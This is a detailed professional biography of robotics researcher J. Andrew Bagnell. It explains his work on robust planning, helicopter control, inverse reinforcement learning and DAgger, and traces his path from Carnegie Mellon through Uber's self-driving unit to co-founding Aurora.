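# J. Andrew Bagnell: a professional biography

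## Education and doctoral research at Carnegie Mellon

J. Andrew (Drew) Bagnell is a machine learning and robotics researcher and a co-founder of Aurora Innovation, which develops self-driving trucks. He received his doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh in 2004 and then taught there, working largely on ways for robots to learn from human experts. He later led perception work at Uber's self-driving unit, which he left to start Aurora. The company's web page *Drew Bagnell* lists him as chief scientist and as a consulting professor at Carnegie Mellon. Outside the research literature, he is best known for arguing that a self-driving system should learn from human drivers but have parts that engineers can check. In Korosec's *Aurora Is The Secretive Startup From the Best Minds in Self-Driving Cars* (2017), Chris Urmson, Aurora's chief executive and Bagnell's co-founder, described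 him as "probably one of the top five applied machine learning people on the planet".

Bagnell earned a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering, with highest honors, at the University of Florida in 1998, according to *Drew Bagnell*, a biography on the lecture site VideoLectures. The biography also states that he joined Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute in 2000 as a National Science Foundation fellow and earned a master's degree there in 2002. The 2000 date is probably a year late. *Driven*, a profile of Urmson by Index Ventures, an investor in Aurora, describes Bagnell as an incoming graduate student in the summer of 1999 who met Urmson that August on the department's rafting trip. Korosec also dates their first meeting to 1999. The two worked in separate areas and didn't discuss starting a company until many years later.

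### Policies, rewards and models

Bagnell's early research is about choosing actions when their outcomes are uncertain. A policy is a rule that determines which action a robot or program takes in each situation. A reward function is a formula that scores how good or bad a situation or course of action is. In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy by trying actions, receiving scores from the reward function, and gradually shifting toward the actions that score better.

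The usual mathematical model for this is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. Suppose a robot has to carry a parcel across a wet floor. Its states are waiting at the near side, standing at the far side, and lying on the floor. Its actions are to cross fast or to cross slowly. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after each action; say a fast crossing ends in a fall 5 percent of the time and a slow one never does. The rewards are 10 points for a quick delivery, 3 for a late one and −30 for a fall. Crossing fast then earns an average of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 30 = 8 points, against 3 for crossing slowly, so the best policy is to cross fast. Real problems usually involve long chains of such choices, and the value of an action has to include any later rewards it may lead to. The word "Markov" refers to the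 assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there.

Real robots rarely fit this picture. A robot often has to guess its state from noisy sensor readings alone, a problem called a partially observable Markov decision process. Researchers also have to estimate the transition probabilities (the "model") from limited data. Both difficulties recur in Bagnell's graduate work.

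### A learned driver, 1999

Bagnell wrote his first paper on driving before he moved to Pittsburgh. *Stabilizing Human Control Strategies through Reinforcement Learning* (Nechyba and Bagnell, 1999) combined learning from a human driver with reinforcement learning. Both were then at the University of Florida, and Michael Nechyba had completed his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon the year before. In *Learning and Validation of Human Control Strategies*, Nechyba (1998) had used a graphic driving simulator to collect data on how people steer and brake.

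In the 1999 experiment, a person called Larry in the paper drove two randomly generated 20-kilometer roads in a simulator, for about ten minutes each. The first run was used for training and the second for testing. The model received the car's recent motion, the model's own recent commands and a description of the next 100 meters of road. A neural network controlled the steering, which changes smoothly. The pedals were harder to model because a driver jumps from gas to brake, and two nearly identical situations can call for opposite actions. So Nechyba and Bagnell sorted all situations into 512 types and counted how often Larry chose each of eight pedal actions in each type. The model then chose its pedal action at random, with probabilities matching how often Larry had chosen each action in that type of situation.

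The hybrid model imitated Larry well, scoring 0.57 for similarity to his driving on a scale from 0 to 1, while a model that also used neural networks for the pedals scored 0.08. But the hybrid kept leaving the road. Larry would approach the edge in a curve and brake just in time. The model drew its actions at random, so it sometimes braked slightly too late for the car to hold the curve.

The program then used reinforcement learning to correct Larry's learned policy, with a reward of −1 for every moment off the road. If the car lost sight of the road, the simulator put it back at the start and also applied the penalty for the previous 50 steps. Without this extra penalty, the program could have learned to get a drifting car lost so that a reset would return it to safety. To keep the policy close to Larry's, the algorithm changed the pedal policy only in types of situation that tended to go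 badly and where another action looked clearly better. Each change moved the policy 5 percent of the way toward that action.

| Driver | Average speed (mph) | Share of driving off the road | Similarity to Larry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larry | 73.1 | 1.63% | 0.75 (one run against the other) |
| Learned model | 72.4 | 9.02% | 0.57 |
| Model after reinforcement learning | 70.1 | 1.23% | 0.45 |

The original model rarely got further than 5 kilometers without losing the road entirely, while the corrected model finished 100-kilometer courses without losing it. The correction lowered the similarity score by about a fifth, which seems more than the small loss of fidelity that Nechyba and Bagnell describe. The corrected model also spent less time off the road than Larry did. These results come from one person's driving in one simulator.

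Bagnell returned to the paper 25 years later in *AI Transparency*, a post on Aurora's site (Bagnell, 2024). The post discusses end-to-end driving, in which one learned model turns sensor data into driving commands or a path without separately checked intermediate steps. In a footnote, he links to the 1999 paper and remarks that he has published "a bit" on the subject himself. The 1999 work fits the term only loosely, because the simulator supplied the car's speed and the shape of the road. The model therefore didn't have to make sense of camera images, which is the hardest part of a modern end-to-end system.

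### Flying a helicopter, 2001

Bagnell's doctoral adviser at Carnegie Mellon was Jeff Schneider, according to Neurotree's *J Andrew Bagnell* and the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Jeff Gerard Schneider*. Their joint work addressed problems that arise from using an estimated model.

The common practice at the time, called certainty equivalence, was to fit the single most likely model to the data and then plan as though it were true. This is risky when data are scarce. If the robot with the parcel has crossed the wet floor four times without falling, a low fall rate fits that record best, but a high one is still quite possible. A planner that uses only the most likely model ignores the possibility of a high rate and may choose a policy that works only if the estimate is right.

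In *Autonomous Helicopter Control using Reinforcement Learning Policy Search Methods*, Bagnell and Schneider (2001) evaluated controllers across a range of models, each weighted by its probability. Because computing the best possible policy is generally intractable when the state is only partly observable, they used policy search, which involves choosing a simple form of controller and looking for the version that performs best. Their main criterion was average reward over the possible models. A controller that does very well under the most likely model but crashes under several others gets a poor average, and earlier work had found that choosing by the average gave safer controllers. They also briefly considered criteria that put more weight on robustness or exploration.

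They then flew a real helicopter with the learned controller and reported that it was robust and performed well. Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010) describe the result as sustained autonomous hover. Hovering is difficult because a helicopter's dynamics are noisy, asymmetric and nonlinear, and helicopters are widely thought to be much harder to control than fixed-wing aircraft. The result was still limited, as Abbeel, Coates and Ng credit later groups with both hovering and accurate flight.

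The VideoLectures biography lists "developing the first reinforcement learning algorithm for helicopter control" among Bagnell's key contributions. As worded, this claim is doubtful, because *Helicopter flight control design using a learning control approach* had applied neural dynamic programming to an industrial-scale helicopter model a year before Bagnell and Schneider's work. In neural dynamic programming, neural networks learn to control a system by estimating future costs. *Helicopter tracking control using direct neural dynamic programming* (Enns and Si, 2001) extended the method from keeping the aircraft steady to maneuvering it. Helder's later thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for Helicopter Flight Control*, treats both this method and Bagnell and Schneider's policy search as reinforcement learning for helicopters.

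The Carnegie Mellon work stands out because Bagnell and Schneider flew a learned controller on a real helicopter. Enns and Si tested their designs on a simulated Apache, and the other hovering flights that Abbeel and colleagues mention date from 2004 and 2006. The record therefore supports the claim "first to fly a real helicopter with reinforcement learning" much better than "first algorithm".

### The best policy for the worst model

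Averaging over models requires knowing how probable each one is. In *Solving Uncertain Markov Decision Problems*, which came out in August, three months after the helicopter paper, Bagnell, Ng and Schneider (2001) examined a rule that does not need these probabilities. Under this rule, one lists the models that might be true and chooses the policy whose worst result across them is best. Andrew Ng also worked on helicopter control in the following years.

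The wet floor example shows how the two rules differ. Suppose the floor may have good or poor grip, and a fast crossing ends in a fall 5 percent of the time with good grip and 25 percent of the time with poor grip. With the same rewards as before, a fast crossing with poor grip is worth 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 30 = 0 points.

| Action | Good grip | Poor grip | Average, if both are equally likely | Worst case |
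|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross fast | 8 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Cross slowly | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A planner that maximizes the average score sends the robot across fast, because a fast crossing averages 4 points and a slow one 3. The robust planner sends it slowly, because a slow crossing guarantees 3 points and a fast one guarantees none. The averaging planner switches to the slow crossing only if the chance of poor grip rises above 62.5 percent. The robust planner chooses the slow crossing whether that chance is 60 percent or one in a thousand, as long as poor grip is among the conditions it considers possible.

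With many decisions in a row, the robust rule becomes a game against an imaginary opponent that researchers call nature. The controller picks an action, and nature then picks the least favorable transition probabilities that the list allows. If $V(s)$ stands for the total reward that the controller can guarantee from state $s$, then

$$V(s) = \max_a \; \min_{p \in P(s,a)} \Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s')\,V(s') \Big]$$

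Here $r(s,a)$ is the immediate reward for action $a$, $P(s,a)$ is the set of transition probabilities that nature may choose from, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Without the "min", this is the standard equation for an ordinary Markov decision process.

Bagnell and colleagues showed that the problem is NP-hard in general, which means that nobody knows a method that stays fast as the problem grows. It becomes tractable when the set of models is convex, meaning that any blend of two allowed models is also allowed. Permitting every fall rate from 5 to 25 percent would meet that condition and leave the robust choice in the example unchanged. They also found the method useful when the Markov assumption almost holds. When a robot rounds off its sensor readings, it records several different positions as the same state, so what happens next depends partly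 on history. If the set of models is wide enough to cover that variation, the robot's real performance will be at least as good as the worst-case value.

The main objection to the robust rule is that it is too cautious. A single far-fetched model on the list can determine the whole policy, and a robot that always prepares for the slickest possible floor will deliver most of its parcels late. *Robust, Risk-Sensitive, and Data-driven Control of Markov Decision Processes*, a later study, softens the rule by penalizing nature for choosing unlikely models. The study also gives a computational reason, apart from safety, to plan for the worst case. Most ways of planning with probabilities over models are at least NP-hard, while the worst-case game has convenient mathematical structure, provided that nature can choose separately for each state and action.

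The idea became standard. Buffet and Aberdeen, in *Robust Planning with (L)RTDP*, call the search for the best policy under the worst model the usual approach when the model is uncertain. Bagnell shares the credit with others. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* (2021) cites the 2001 report, along with papers by Nilim and El Ghaoui and by Iyengar from 2004 and 2005, for treating nature as an adversary, but credits the robust version of the equation above only to the later papers. Work on such problems continues in *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) and *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026), among others.

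### The thesis

Bagnell finished his doctorate in August 2004 with the thesis "Learning Decisions: Robustness, Uncertainty, and Approximation". It criticizes classical optimal control, the older engineering theory of how best to steer a system. Classical methods typically assume that the controller knows the exact state of the system. Bagnell (2004) objects that real problems never meet this condition. He considers it perhaps more serious that the classical algorithms can fail badly, rather than get gradually worse, when the assumption is false.

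In the thesis, uncertainty is first of all this lack of perfect information about the state. Approximation is needed because large problems have too many states to work through one by one. If ten quantities describe a robot's situation and each can take ten values, there are already ten billion states, so a program has to estimate the worth of most of them from a simpler formula. Gordon (1999) had described a dilemma in choosing that formula in an earlier Carnegie Mellon thesis, *Approximate Solutions to Markov Decision Processes*. Simple formulas do not scale to large problems, and complicated ones prevent analysis of what the algorithm will do. Bagnell cites Gordon's earlier work on this difficulty.

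Bagnell takes up robustness, the concern of the 2001 papers, in a wider setting. A learned controller has to cope with errors in the estimated model and with the fact that no model of manageable size captures a real machine's dynamics exactly. He connects the need for robustness to the environments robots work in, where failure can have serious consequences. He treats the three problems as intertwined, presents new classes of algorithms for them, considers how much computation each needs, and uses case studies to motivate and demonstrate the methods. On his faculty page, the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *J. Andrew (Drew) Bagnell*, he still singles out systems "for which we can obtain at best a partial model".

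## Faculty work at Carnegie Mellon: learning from human experts

Bagnell stayed at Carnegie Mellon after his doctorate. Aurora lists him as a professor there from 2004 to 2018, though from January 2015 he also worked in industry. He held posts at the Robotics Institute and the National Robotics Engineering Center (NREC), the university's center for applied robotics, with a cross-appointment in the Machine Learning Department. The VideoLectures biography, *Drew Bagnell*, gives his rank as assistant research professor. It is undated but probably from around 2010, since it mentions a decade of work in the field and the site's newer page, *Drew Bagnell*, shows the same text beside a talk from January 2010. He was an associate professor by June 2014, when the CMU Robotics Institute (2014) used that title in a grant announcement. He still held that rank in April 2016, according to *Celebration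 of Education Awards* (2016) in The Piper, the university's community newsletter.

In 2007 Bagnell belonged to Tartan Racing, the team that won the Urban Challenge, a contest for driverless cars run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The team brought together Carnegie Mellon, General Motors, Caterpillar and Continental, and Urmson was its director of technology. Its car, Boss, had to change lanes, take its turn at intersections and avoid obstacles. *Autonomous driving in urban environments* (Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues, 2008) reports that Boss qualified first and then won the 85-kilometer final. Bagnell co-authored that paper and was one of 38 co-authors on the team's April 2007 technical paper, *Tartan Racing* (Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues, 2007). These long author lists show that he was on the team, but not which part of the car he worked on.

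### Where the reward function comes from

Planning methods need someone to write a reward function. The wet-floor example gave the numbers, but they are much harder to choose for a robot crossing rough country. Someone has to decide, for instance, how much dense brush the robot should drive through to avoid a small ditch. Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2010), in *Learning from Demonstration for Autonomous Navigation in Complex Unstructured Terrain*, observe that people drive well off-road but are bad at spelling out their preferences.

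Much of Bagnell's faculty research therefore starts from demonstrations. Imitation learning means learning a policy from demonstrations by an expert, usually a person. The most direct version copies the expert's action in each situation, as the ALVINN system did in 1989 when it learned to steer from images of the road. In *Learning to Search*, Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell call this approach myopic. A program that only predicts the next action cannot work out where that action leads, unless an engineer has already encoded the long-term consequences in its inputs.

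Inverse reinforcement learning, also called inverse optimal control, infers the reward function that would explain an expert's behavior. An ordinary planner can then use that function to plan ahead, even in places where the expert never drove. Roboticists often write in terms of costs, which are negative rewards.

### Maximum margin planning and LEARCH

Bagnell's first major method of this kind appeared in 2006 in *Maximum Margin Planning*, written with Ratliff and Zinkevich. The method learns a cost function that makes the planner's best route imitate the expert's. The program computes a cost for every patch of ground from features such as slope or plant density, and a planner finds the lowest-cost path. The program then raises the cost of the kinds of ground on the planner's path, lowers the cost of the kinds on the expert's path, and plans again.

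Suppose a robot can cross 10 squares of bushes or go around them over 14 squares of grass, and the expert goes around. If every square costs 1 at first, the planner goes through the bushes, because that route costs 10 and the detour costs 14. If each round raises the cost of bushes by 10 percent and lowers the cost of grass by 10 percent, the route through the bushes costs 11 after one round and the detour costs 12.6. After two rounds they cost 12.1 and 11.3, so the planner takes the expert's route.

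If training stopped there, the gap between the two costs would be narrow, and the planner could choose the bushes again on a slightly different landscape. So during training the program discounts ground off the expert's path. With a discount of 0.1 per square, the bushes cost 11.1 in the second round, which is still cheaper than the detour. A third round brings the true costs to 13.3 for the bushes and 10.2 for the detour. The gap forced by the discount is the "margin" in the method's name.

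The original method computed costs as weighted sums of features. Ratliff, David Silver and Bagnell developed LEARCH ("learning to search"), a family of methods for learning more complicated cost functions. One of these methods adjusts the logarithm of the cost, so it makes percentage changes like those above and keeps every cost positive, as many planners require.

The main field test used Crusher, an off-road vehicle that NREC had built. In *Learning for Autonomous Navigation*, Bagnell, Bradley and colleagues (2010) describe its task as driving safely between waypoints 0.2 to 2 kilometers apart as quickly as possible. Crusher planned with a cost map made beforehand from satellite and aerial data, and updated it from its own cameras and laser scanners. Silver and colleagues drove one course at each of two sites, changing only the premade map between runs. They scored each run by the total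 cost that the onboard system recorded. That system still used a hand-tuned cost function, so the learned costs were not used to score the runs.

| Site and advance map | Distance (km) | Average speed (m/s) | Total cost | Highest cost at any point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First site, learned | 6.63 | 2.59 | 11,108 | 23.6 |
| First site, hand-engineered | 6.49 | 2.38 | 14,385 | 264.5 |
| Second site, learned | 6.01 | 2.32 | 17,942 | 100.2 |
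| Second site, hand-engineered | 5.81 | 2.23 | 21,220 | 517.9 |

With the learned maps, Crusher drove slightly farther, but its total traversal cost was 23 percent lower at the first site and 15 percent lower at the second. There were only two pairs of runs, and the gain in speed was significant only at the 10 percent level. The saving in labor is clearer. In a timed comparison at another site, an expert took 60 minutes to engineer a map and 12 minutes to draw example paths for a learned one, which also matched held-out human routes better. Crusher later used learned maps for more than 600 kilometers of sponsor-monitored driving.

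Silver and colleagues then replaced the onboard cost function too. Over three years, engineers had made 145 changes to its structure and more than 300 to its parameters. The replacement learned from about 3 kilometers of demonstrated driving, which took a few hours of human time. In trials totaling over 150 kilometers, the best learned version drove a little faster than the engineered one and needed about as many emergency stops (3.0 per 100 stretches between waypoints, compared with 2.7 for the engineered version).

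One learned version did worse, with 5.4 stops. Silver and colleagues had trained it using only Crusher's long-range planner, which does not account for how the vehicle can turn, and the resulting costs were too low to steer Crusher around obstacles. A learned cost function may therefore work with one planner and fail with another, which makes it hard to judge on its own.

### Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning

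Margin methods have trouble with imperfect experts. If a driver takes the highway on Monday and the back road on Tuesday for the same trip, no cost function can give each route a clearly lower cost than the other. The opposite problem is that many reward functions explain the same behavior. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every route optimal, so it is consistent with anything a driver does.

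Brian Ziebart, Andrew Maas, Bagnell and Anind Dey dealt with both problems by predicting probabilities. In the model that Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed, the probability of a path grows exponentially with its reward:

$$P(\text{path}) = \frac{e^{\,\text{reward}(\text{path})}}{Z}$$

Here $Z$ is the sum of $e^{\text{reward}}$ over all the possible paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. If there are two routes, with rewards of −1 and −2, then $e^{-1}$ is about 0.368 and $e^{-2}$ about 0.135. The better route has a probability of 0.368 / 0.503, or about 73 percent, and the worse one about 27 percent, so a driver who sometimes takes the worse route no longer contradicts the model. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so −11 and −12 would give the same split.

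The exponential comes from the principle of maximum entropy. The model has to match the expert's average for each feature of a trip, such as miles of interstate or number of left turns. Many sets of probabilities do that, and the principle selects the one that adds no other preference among paths. If drivers cover an average of 6 miles of interstate per trip and the model predicts 4, training raises the reward for interstate miles. When all the averages agree, the model's routes earn as much on average as the drivers' do under any reward that is a weighted sum of those features. The guarantee doesn't cover things drivers care about that the features leave out, such as scenery.

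Assigning probabilities to whole paths also avoids a flaw in models that choose one turn at a time. If two of three equally good routes share their first road, a turn-by-turn model gives each first road 50 percent and then splits the shared road's half between its two routes, so the routes get 50, 25 and 25 percent. The maximum entropy model gives each route a third.

Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS records from 25 Yellow Cab drivers around Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. They described each route by 22 counts, including miles on each type of road and turns of each kind. After dropping trips that were too short, circular or noisy, they trained on a fifth of the remaining trips and tested on the other 7,403. Each method predicted a trip's route from its start and end points.

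| Method | Average share of the route predicted | Trips with at least 90% of the route predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by expected travel time | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Turn-by-turn model (better of two versions) | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The improvements were statistically significant, but the lead over the turn-by-turn model is only about one point in the first column and two in the second. The probabilities probably matter more, because they help answer questions that a single best route can't. In a companion paper, *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) also predicted a driver's next turn and inferred the destination from the part of the route already driven.

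The 2008 method was exact only where each action has a single possible outcome, as on a road map. For uncertain outcomes, it used an approximation that assumed chance has little effect on how people behave. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey followed it in 2010 with a version called maximum causal entropy. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Gleave and Toyer describe this version as the most popular formulation of inverse reinforcement learning.

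### DAgger

Bagnell's other well-known contribution concerns why direct copying fails. A program trained on an expert's driving learns only from the situations the expert gets into. Once it makes a mistake, it may face a situation that no demonstration covers, make another mistake there, and drift further from the demonstrations. This may be partly why the 1999 imitation of Larry rarely got past 5 kilometers.

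Stéphane Ross and Bagnell quantified the problem in 2010. If a task lasts $T$ steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1, and the learner departs from the expert's choice at rate $e$ in situations the expert meets, plain copying can add as much as $T^2 e$ to the expert's total penalty. With $T = 100$ and $e = 0.001$, the learner has about a 10 percent chance of slipping somewhere in the run, and an early slip can spoil nearly all 100 steps, so the bound is 100² × 0.001 = 10. Plain copying often does better than this worst case, but on some problems the penalty does grow with the square of $T$.

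Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) presented the remedy the next year in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), first trains a policy on the expert's demonstrations, as usual. The policy then acts, and the expert labels each state it reaches with the action he or she would have taken there. DAgger adds these labels to the earlier data, trains a new policy on all of it, and repeats. The training data thus comes to include recoveries from the learner's own mistakes.

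Under the right conditions, the added cost falls to about $uTe$, plus a constant that does not grow with $T$. Here $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right afterward. In the example, if $u$ is 1, $uTe$ is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1, compared with 10 for plain copying. If recovering from a mistake takes the equivalent of five bad steps, $uTe$ is 0.5. If one mistake ruins the rest of the run, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the advantage disappears.

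The comparison also makes DAgger look slightly better than it is, because the meaning of $e$ differs slightly between the two bounds. For DAgger, it is the error rate on states that the learners reach, which may be harder than the expert's, and it is small only if a single policy of the chosen type does well across all of them. The guarantee also requires a number of training rounds roughly proportional to $uT$ and a "no-regret" learning method, meaning one whose average loss approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. It applies to the best policy found during training, which may not be the last.

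Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game whose track floats in space, so a kart can fall off at any point. A person demonstrated the steering, and a simple linear controller learned to steer from a shrunken image of the screen. Plain copying did not improve with more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike and the controller learned nothing from them about recovering. With SMILe, an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, the kart still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds of training. With DAgger, it almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15.

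A second test, on Super Mario Bros., shows the cause of the problem more clearly. The expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The controller trained to copy it sometimes got stuck against an obstacle because it had no example of how to get out.

In practice, DAgger is demanding for the expert and can endanger other people on the road. The expert has to say how he or she would have steered in situations the learner's driving created, without feeling the car respond. The policy also has to drive while it is only partly trained. The game put a fallen kart back on the track without harm, but a real vehicle would need a simulator or a safety driver.

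### Later research and other collaborators

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning still struggle with scarce or flawed demonstrations and with different rewards that fit the data equally well. They often use maximum entropy methods to choose among those rewards. Bagnell has kept publishing since he left the faculty. The CMU Robotics Institute lists a November 2022 paper he wrote with Gokul Swamy, Sanjiban Choudhury, Steven Wu and four others.

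His faculty work also went beyond these three methods. Neurotree lists papers with Martial Hebert, Siddhartha Srinivasa and others on predicting where pedestrians will walk (2009) and on flying a drone through cluttered natural surroundings with a single camera (2013). He wrote a survey of reinforcement learning in robotics with Jens Kober and Jan Peters (2013). He also helped develop a prosthetic arm that combines signals from the user's brain with computer vision to grasp objects (2016).

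### Honors and teaching

In 2014 Japan's Okawa Foundation for Information and Telecommunications awarded Bagnell an Okawa Research Grant for machine learning in robotics. Two years later, Carnegie Mellon gave him the William H. and Frances S. Ryan Award for Meritorious Teaching. According to The Piper, in 2006 he created Statistical Techniques in Robotics, a graduate course that many robotics students treated as almost compulsory, and he later created two more advanced courses. His nominators called him demanding but very fair.

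The maximum entropy paper won the 2024 Classic Paper Award from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), given for the most influential work from a past edition of its conference. AAAI gave the award to all four authors for "introducing entropy regularization to Reinforcement Learning", which roughly means favoring policies with varied choices. It also cited benefits for forecasting, imitation learning, decision making and aligning AI with people.

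His best-paper awards are less well documented. Aurora's investor site lists awards at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Robotics: Science and Systems, and Neural Information Processing Systems. The company's biography, *Drew Bagnell*, includes the first two but lists ICRA, a large robotics conference, instead of the third. Neither page gives titles or years, so it is unclear which papers won, or whether both lists are incomplete or one is wrong.

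Bagnell also founded the Robotics Institute Summer Scholars program, which began in 2006 and brings undergraduates to Pittsburgh for eleven weeks of research. It is part of a National Science Foundation scheme for undergraduate research. Each student works with a faculty mentor, attends workshops and presents the results. According to The Piper, Bagnell designed, marketed and led the program, and by 2016 several dozen of its alumni had gone on to graduate study in robotics. CMU Robotics Institute's *Meet the 2022 RI Summer Scholars!* (2022) reports 47 scholars from more than 700 applications. The 2024 group had 46 students from 37 universities, according to CMU Robotics Institute's *Meet the 2024 RI Summer Scholars!* (2024).

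## From Uber to Aurora

On February 2, 2015, Uber and Carnegie Mellon announced a research partnership and a new Uber center near the Pittsburgh campus. Uber planned to work with faculty, staff and students on mapping, vehicle safety and autonomy, on campus and at NREC, according to Carnegie Mellon University (2015). Bagnell had already joined Uber in January 2015 and worked there until December 2016, according to Aurora. He worked in the company's self-driving unit, which Uber first called the Advanced Technologies Center and later the Advanced Technologies Group (Uber ATG).

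### Uber's hiring from NREC

Uber soon began hiring from Carnegie Mellon. Fortune (2015), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Uber had hired six principal investigators (the scientists who lead funded research projects) and 34 engineers. Reuters' *One Year After Announcing Pact, the Uber-Carnegie Mellon Partnership Is Stalled* (2016) listed four faculty members and 36 researchers and technicians. Both counts total 40, so they probably describe the same people sorted differently. Bagnell may well be one of the four faculty members, though he kept his university post. Korosec described him in April 2017 as an associate professor on leave.

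The Tribune-Review's *Carnegie Mellon not worried as Uber hires away 40 from robotics center* reported that NREC employed more than 100 people, so the center lost perhaps a third of its staff. Its director and key program directors were among those who left. Higher Ed Dive reported that the center also lost more than $10 million in research funding and had to raise salaries to keep its remaining staff. The Tribune-Review reported only a potential loss of millions, because scientists chosen for federal funding had left.

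The university played the matter down. Andrew Moore, dean of its School of Computer Science, told the Journal about "a tough period of three weeks" in which the staff worked out how to continue their research. Kokalitcheva (2015) reported in *Here's why Uber just gave $5.5M to Carnegie Mellon* that Uber gave the university the money in September 2015 for a new robotics chair and three fellowships. Despite their partnership, Uber and Carnegie Mellon had not worked together on a single project by March 2016, according to faculty and administrators who spoke to Reuters. Herman Herman, by then NREC's director, said the center had no plans for joint research but was open to it.

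### Perception and autonomy architecture

According to Aurora, Bagnell was head of perception and autonomy architect at Uber ATG. Perception is the part of a self-driving system that turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings. Cameras supply images, radar measures distance and speed with radio waves, and lidar measures distance with laser pulses. The software uses this data to detect objects, identify them, and track them over time.

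Tracking a moving object is hard because small errors in position can produce large errors in speed. If the software locates a cyclist ten times a second and each position is off by about 10 centimeters, the difference between two positions is off by about 14 centimeters (10 × √2). A speed calculated from two consecutive positions is then off by about 1.4 meters per second, more than a quarter of a slow cyclist's speed. Using positions a second apart reduces the error to 0.14 meters per second, but a car on the highway travels almost 30 meters in that time. Perception software therefore combines many readings with assumptions about how cyclists usually move.

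Autonomy architecture is the way engineers divide the driving task into parts and decide what each part passes to the next. In a common layout, perception describes the scene, prediction estimates what other road users will do, planning chooses a path, and control turns the path into steering and braking.

The architect must decide how much uncertainty the perception system passes to the planner. Suppose perception rates an object in the lane as 90 percent likely to be an empty bag and 10 percent likely to be a concrete block. A planner that receives only the more likely label drives on. If it receives both probabilities, and the penalty is 1 for braking and 100 for hitting a block, driving on has an expected penalty of 0.1 × 100 = 10. That is higher than the penalty for braking, so the planner brakes. Bagnell's helicopter work with Schneider had dealt with a similar problem.

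Bagnell's job at Uber is much clearer than how he settled such questions there. Korosec credits him with helping to launch Uber's work on autonomy and says he ended up heading the autonomy and perception team. These roles don't establish which designs were his own.

### The founding of Aurora

Bagnell left Uber to start Aurora with Urmson and Sterling Anderson. Urmson had helped build Google's self-driving program from 2009 and was its chief technology officer before he left in August 2016. Anderson had earned a doctorate at MIT, worked at the consulting firm McKinsey, and then led the development of the Model X and the Autopilot driver-assistance system at Tesla. Urmson had admired Anderson's research at MIT and had invited him to speak at Google in 2012. Bagnell was the machine learning specialist of the three. They had never all worked at the same company, but they had held senior jobs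 in three of the industry's most closely watched programs.

Sources differ on when Aurora started. The company's investor page lists Bagnell as chief technical officer from December 2016 but dates the company's formation to 2017. On April 28, 2017, Korosec described Aurora as four months old, which suggests it started in late December, and reported that it began hiring in January. The founders were probably already working in December and formally set up the company in the new year.

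The founders put in $3 million of their own money, and a group of close advisers added $3.1 million. This was very little for a self-driving startup. In February 2017 Ford had invested $1 billion in another one, Argo AI.

Aurora planned to design the combination of sensors, computing, software and data services that a self-driving car needs, and to work with automakers that would put it into their vehicles. It did not intend to build cars or mass-produce sensors. Its first goal was what the engineering association SAE International calls Level 4, in which the system does all of the driving, but only in certain conditions. The plan let Aurora work with several automakers at once and let them keep their brands and customer data. It also made the company dependent on other firms for its vehicles, which caused trouble in 2025.

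Mike Ramsey, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, praised the founders' experience but asked whether they could catch up and how much intellectual property they had. Tesla had sued before Aurora made its plans public, alleging that Anderson had tried to recruit at least a dozen of its engineers and had taken confidential information. Anderson denied wrongdoing, and Tesla withdrew the suit after the two sides reached an agreement.

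Bagnell remained chief technical officer until July 2020 and then became chief scientist. Aurora says he has "led software engineering throughout much of Aurora's history", but gives no dates. If so, he had a large part in the product, but the statement comes from his own company and doesn't separate his work from that of the engineers he led. His personal contribution is easiest to see in what he has published about how a self-driving system should work. The deals, routes and mileage that follow are the company's record.

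### From passenger cars to trucks

Aurora began with passenger vehicles. *Meet Aurora, the Ambitious (and Spunky) Self-Driving Car Startup* (Korosec, 2018) describes the partnerships with Volkswagen and Hyundai that the company announced in January 2018. Volkswagen wanted commercial fleets of self-driving electric vehicles in two to five cities, starting in 2021. Before that, it planned two test fleets using Aurora's technology, one of shared shuttles and one for door-to-door rides.

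That plan didn't last. Volkswagen ended the partnership in 2019, and in 2020 Aurora chose freight as its first commercial product. Paxton (2026), in *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*, explains that trucking is appealing because it is mostly highway driving on known routes and carriers have trouble finding enough drivers. He also notes that the task has proved harder than it looks, and that many self-driving truck companies failed in the early 2020s.

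In December 2020 Aurora agreed to acquire Uber ATG, the unit Bagnell had left to start Aurora. Uber invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal. Aurora listed on Nasdaq in November 2021 by merging with Reinvent Technology Partners Y, a company set up to take another business public.

### Driverless freight

Aurora began hauling customers' freight without a driver in April 2025, on the highway between Dallas and Houston. Within weeks, it put a person back in the driver's seat at the request of Paccar, the trucks' manufacturer, which cited prototype parts in the vehicles. Aurora maintained that its self-driving system, the Aurora Driver, did not need the observer and that the observer would not drive.

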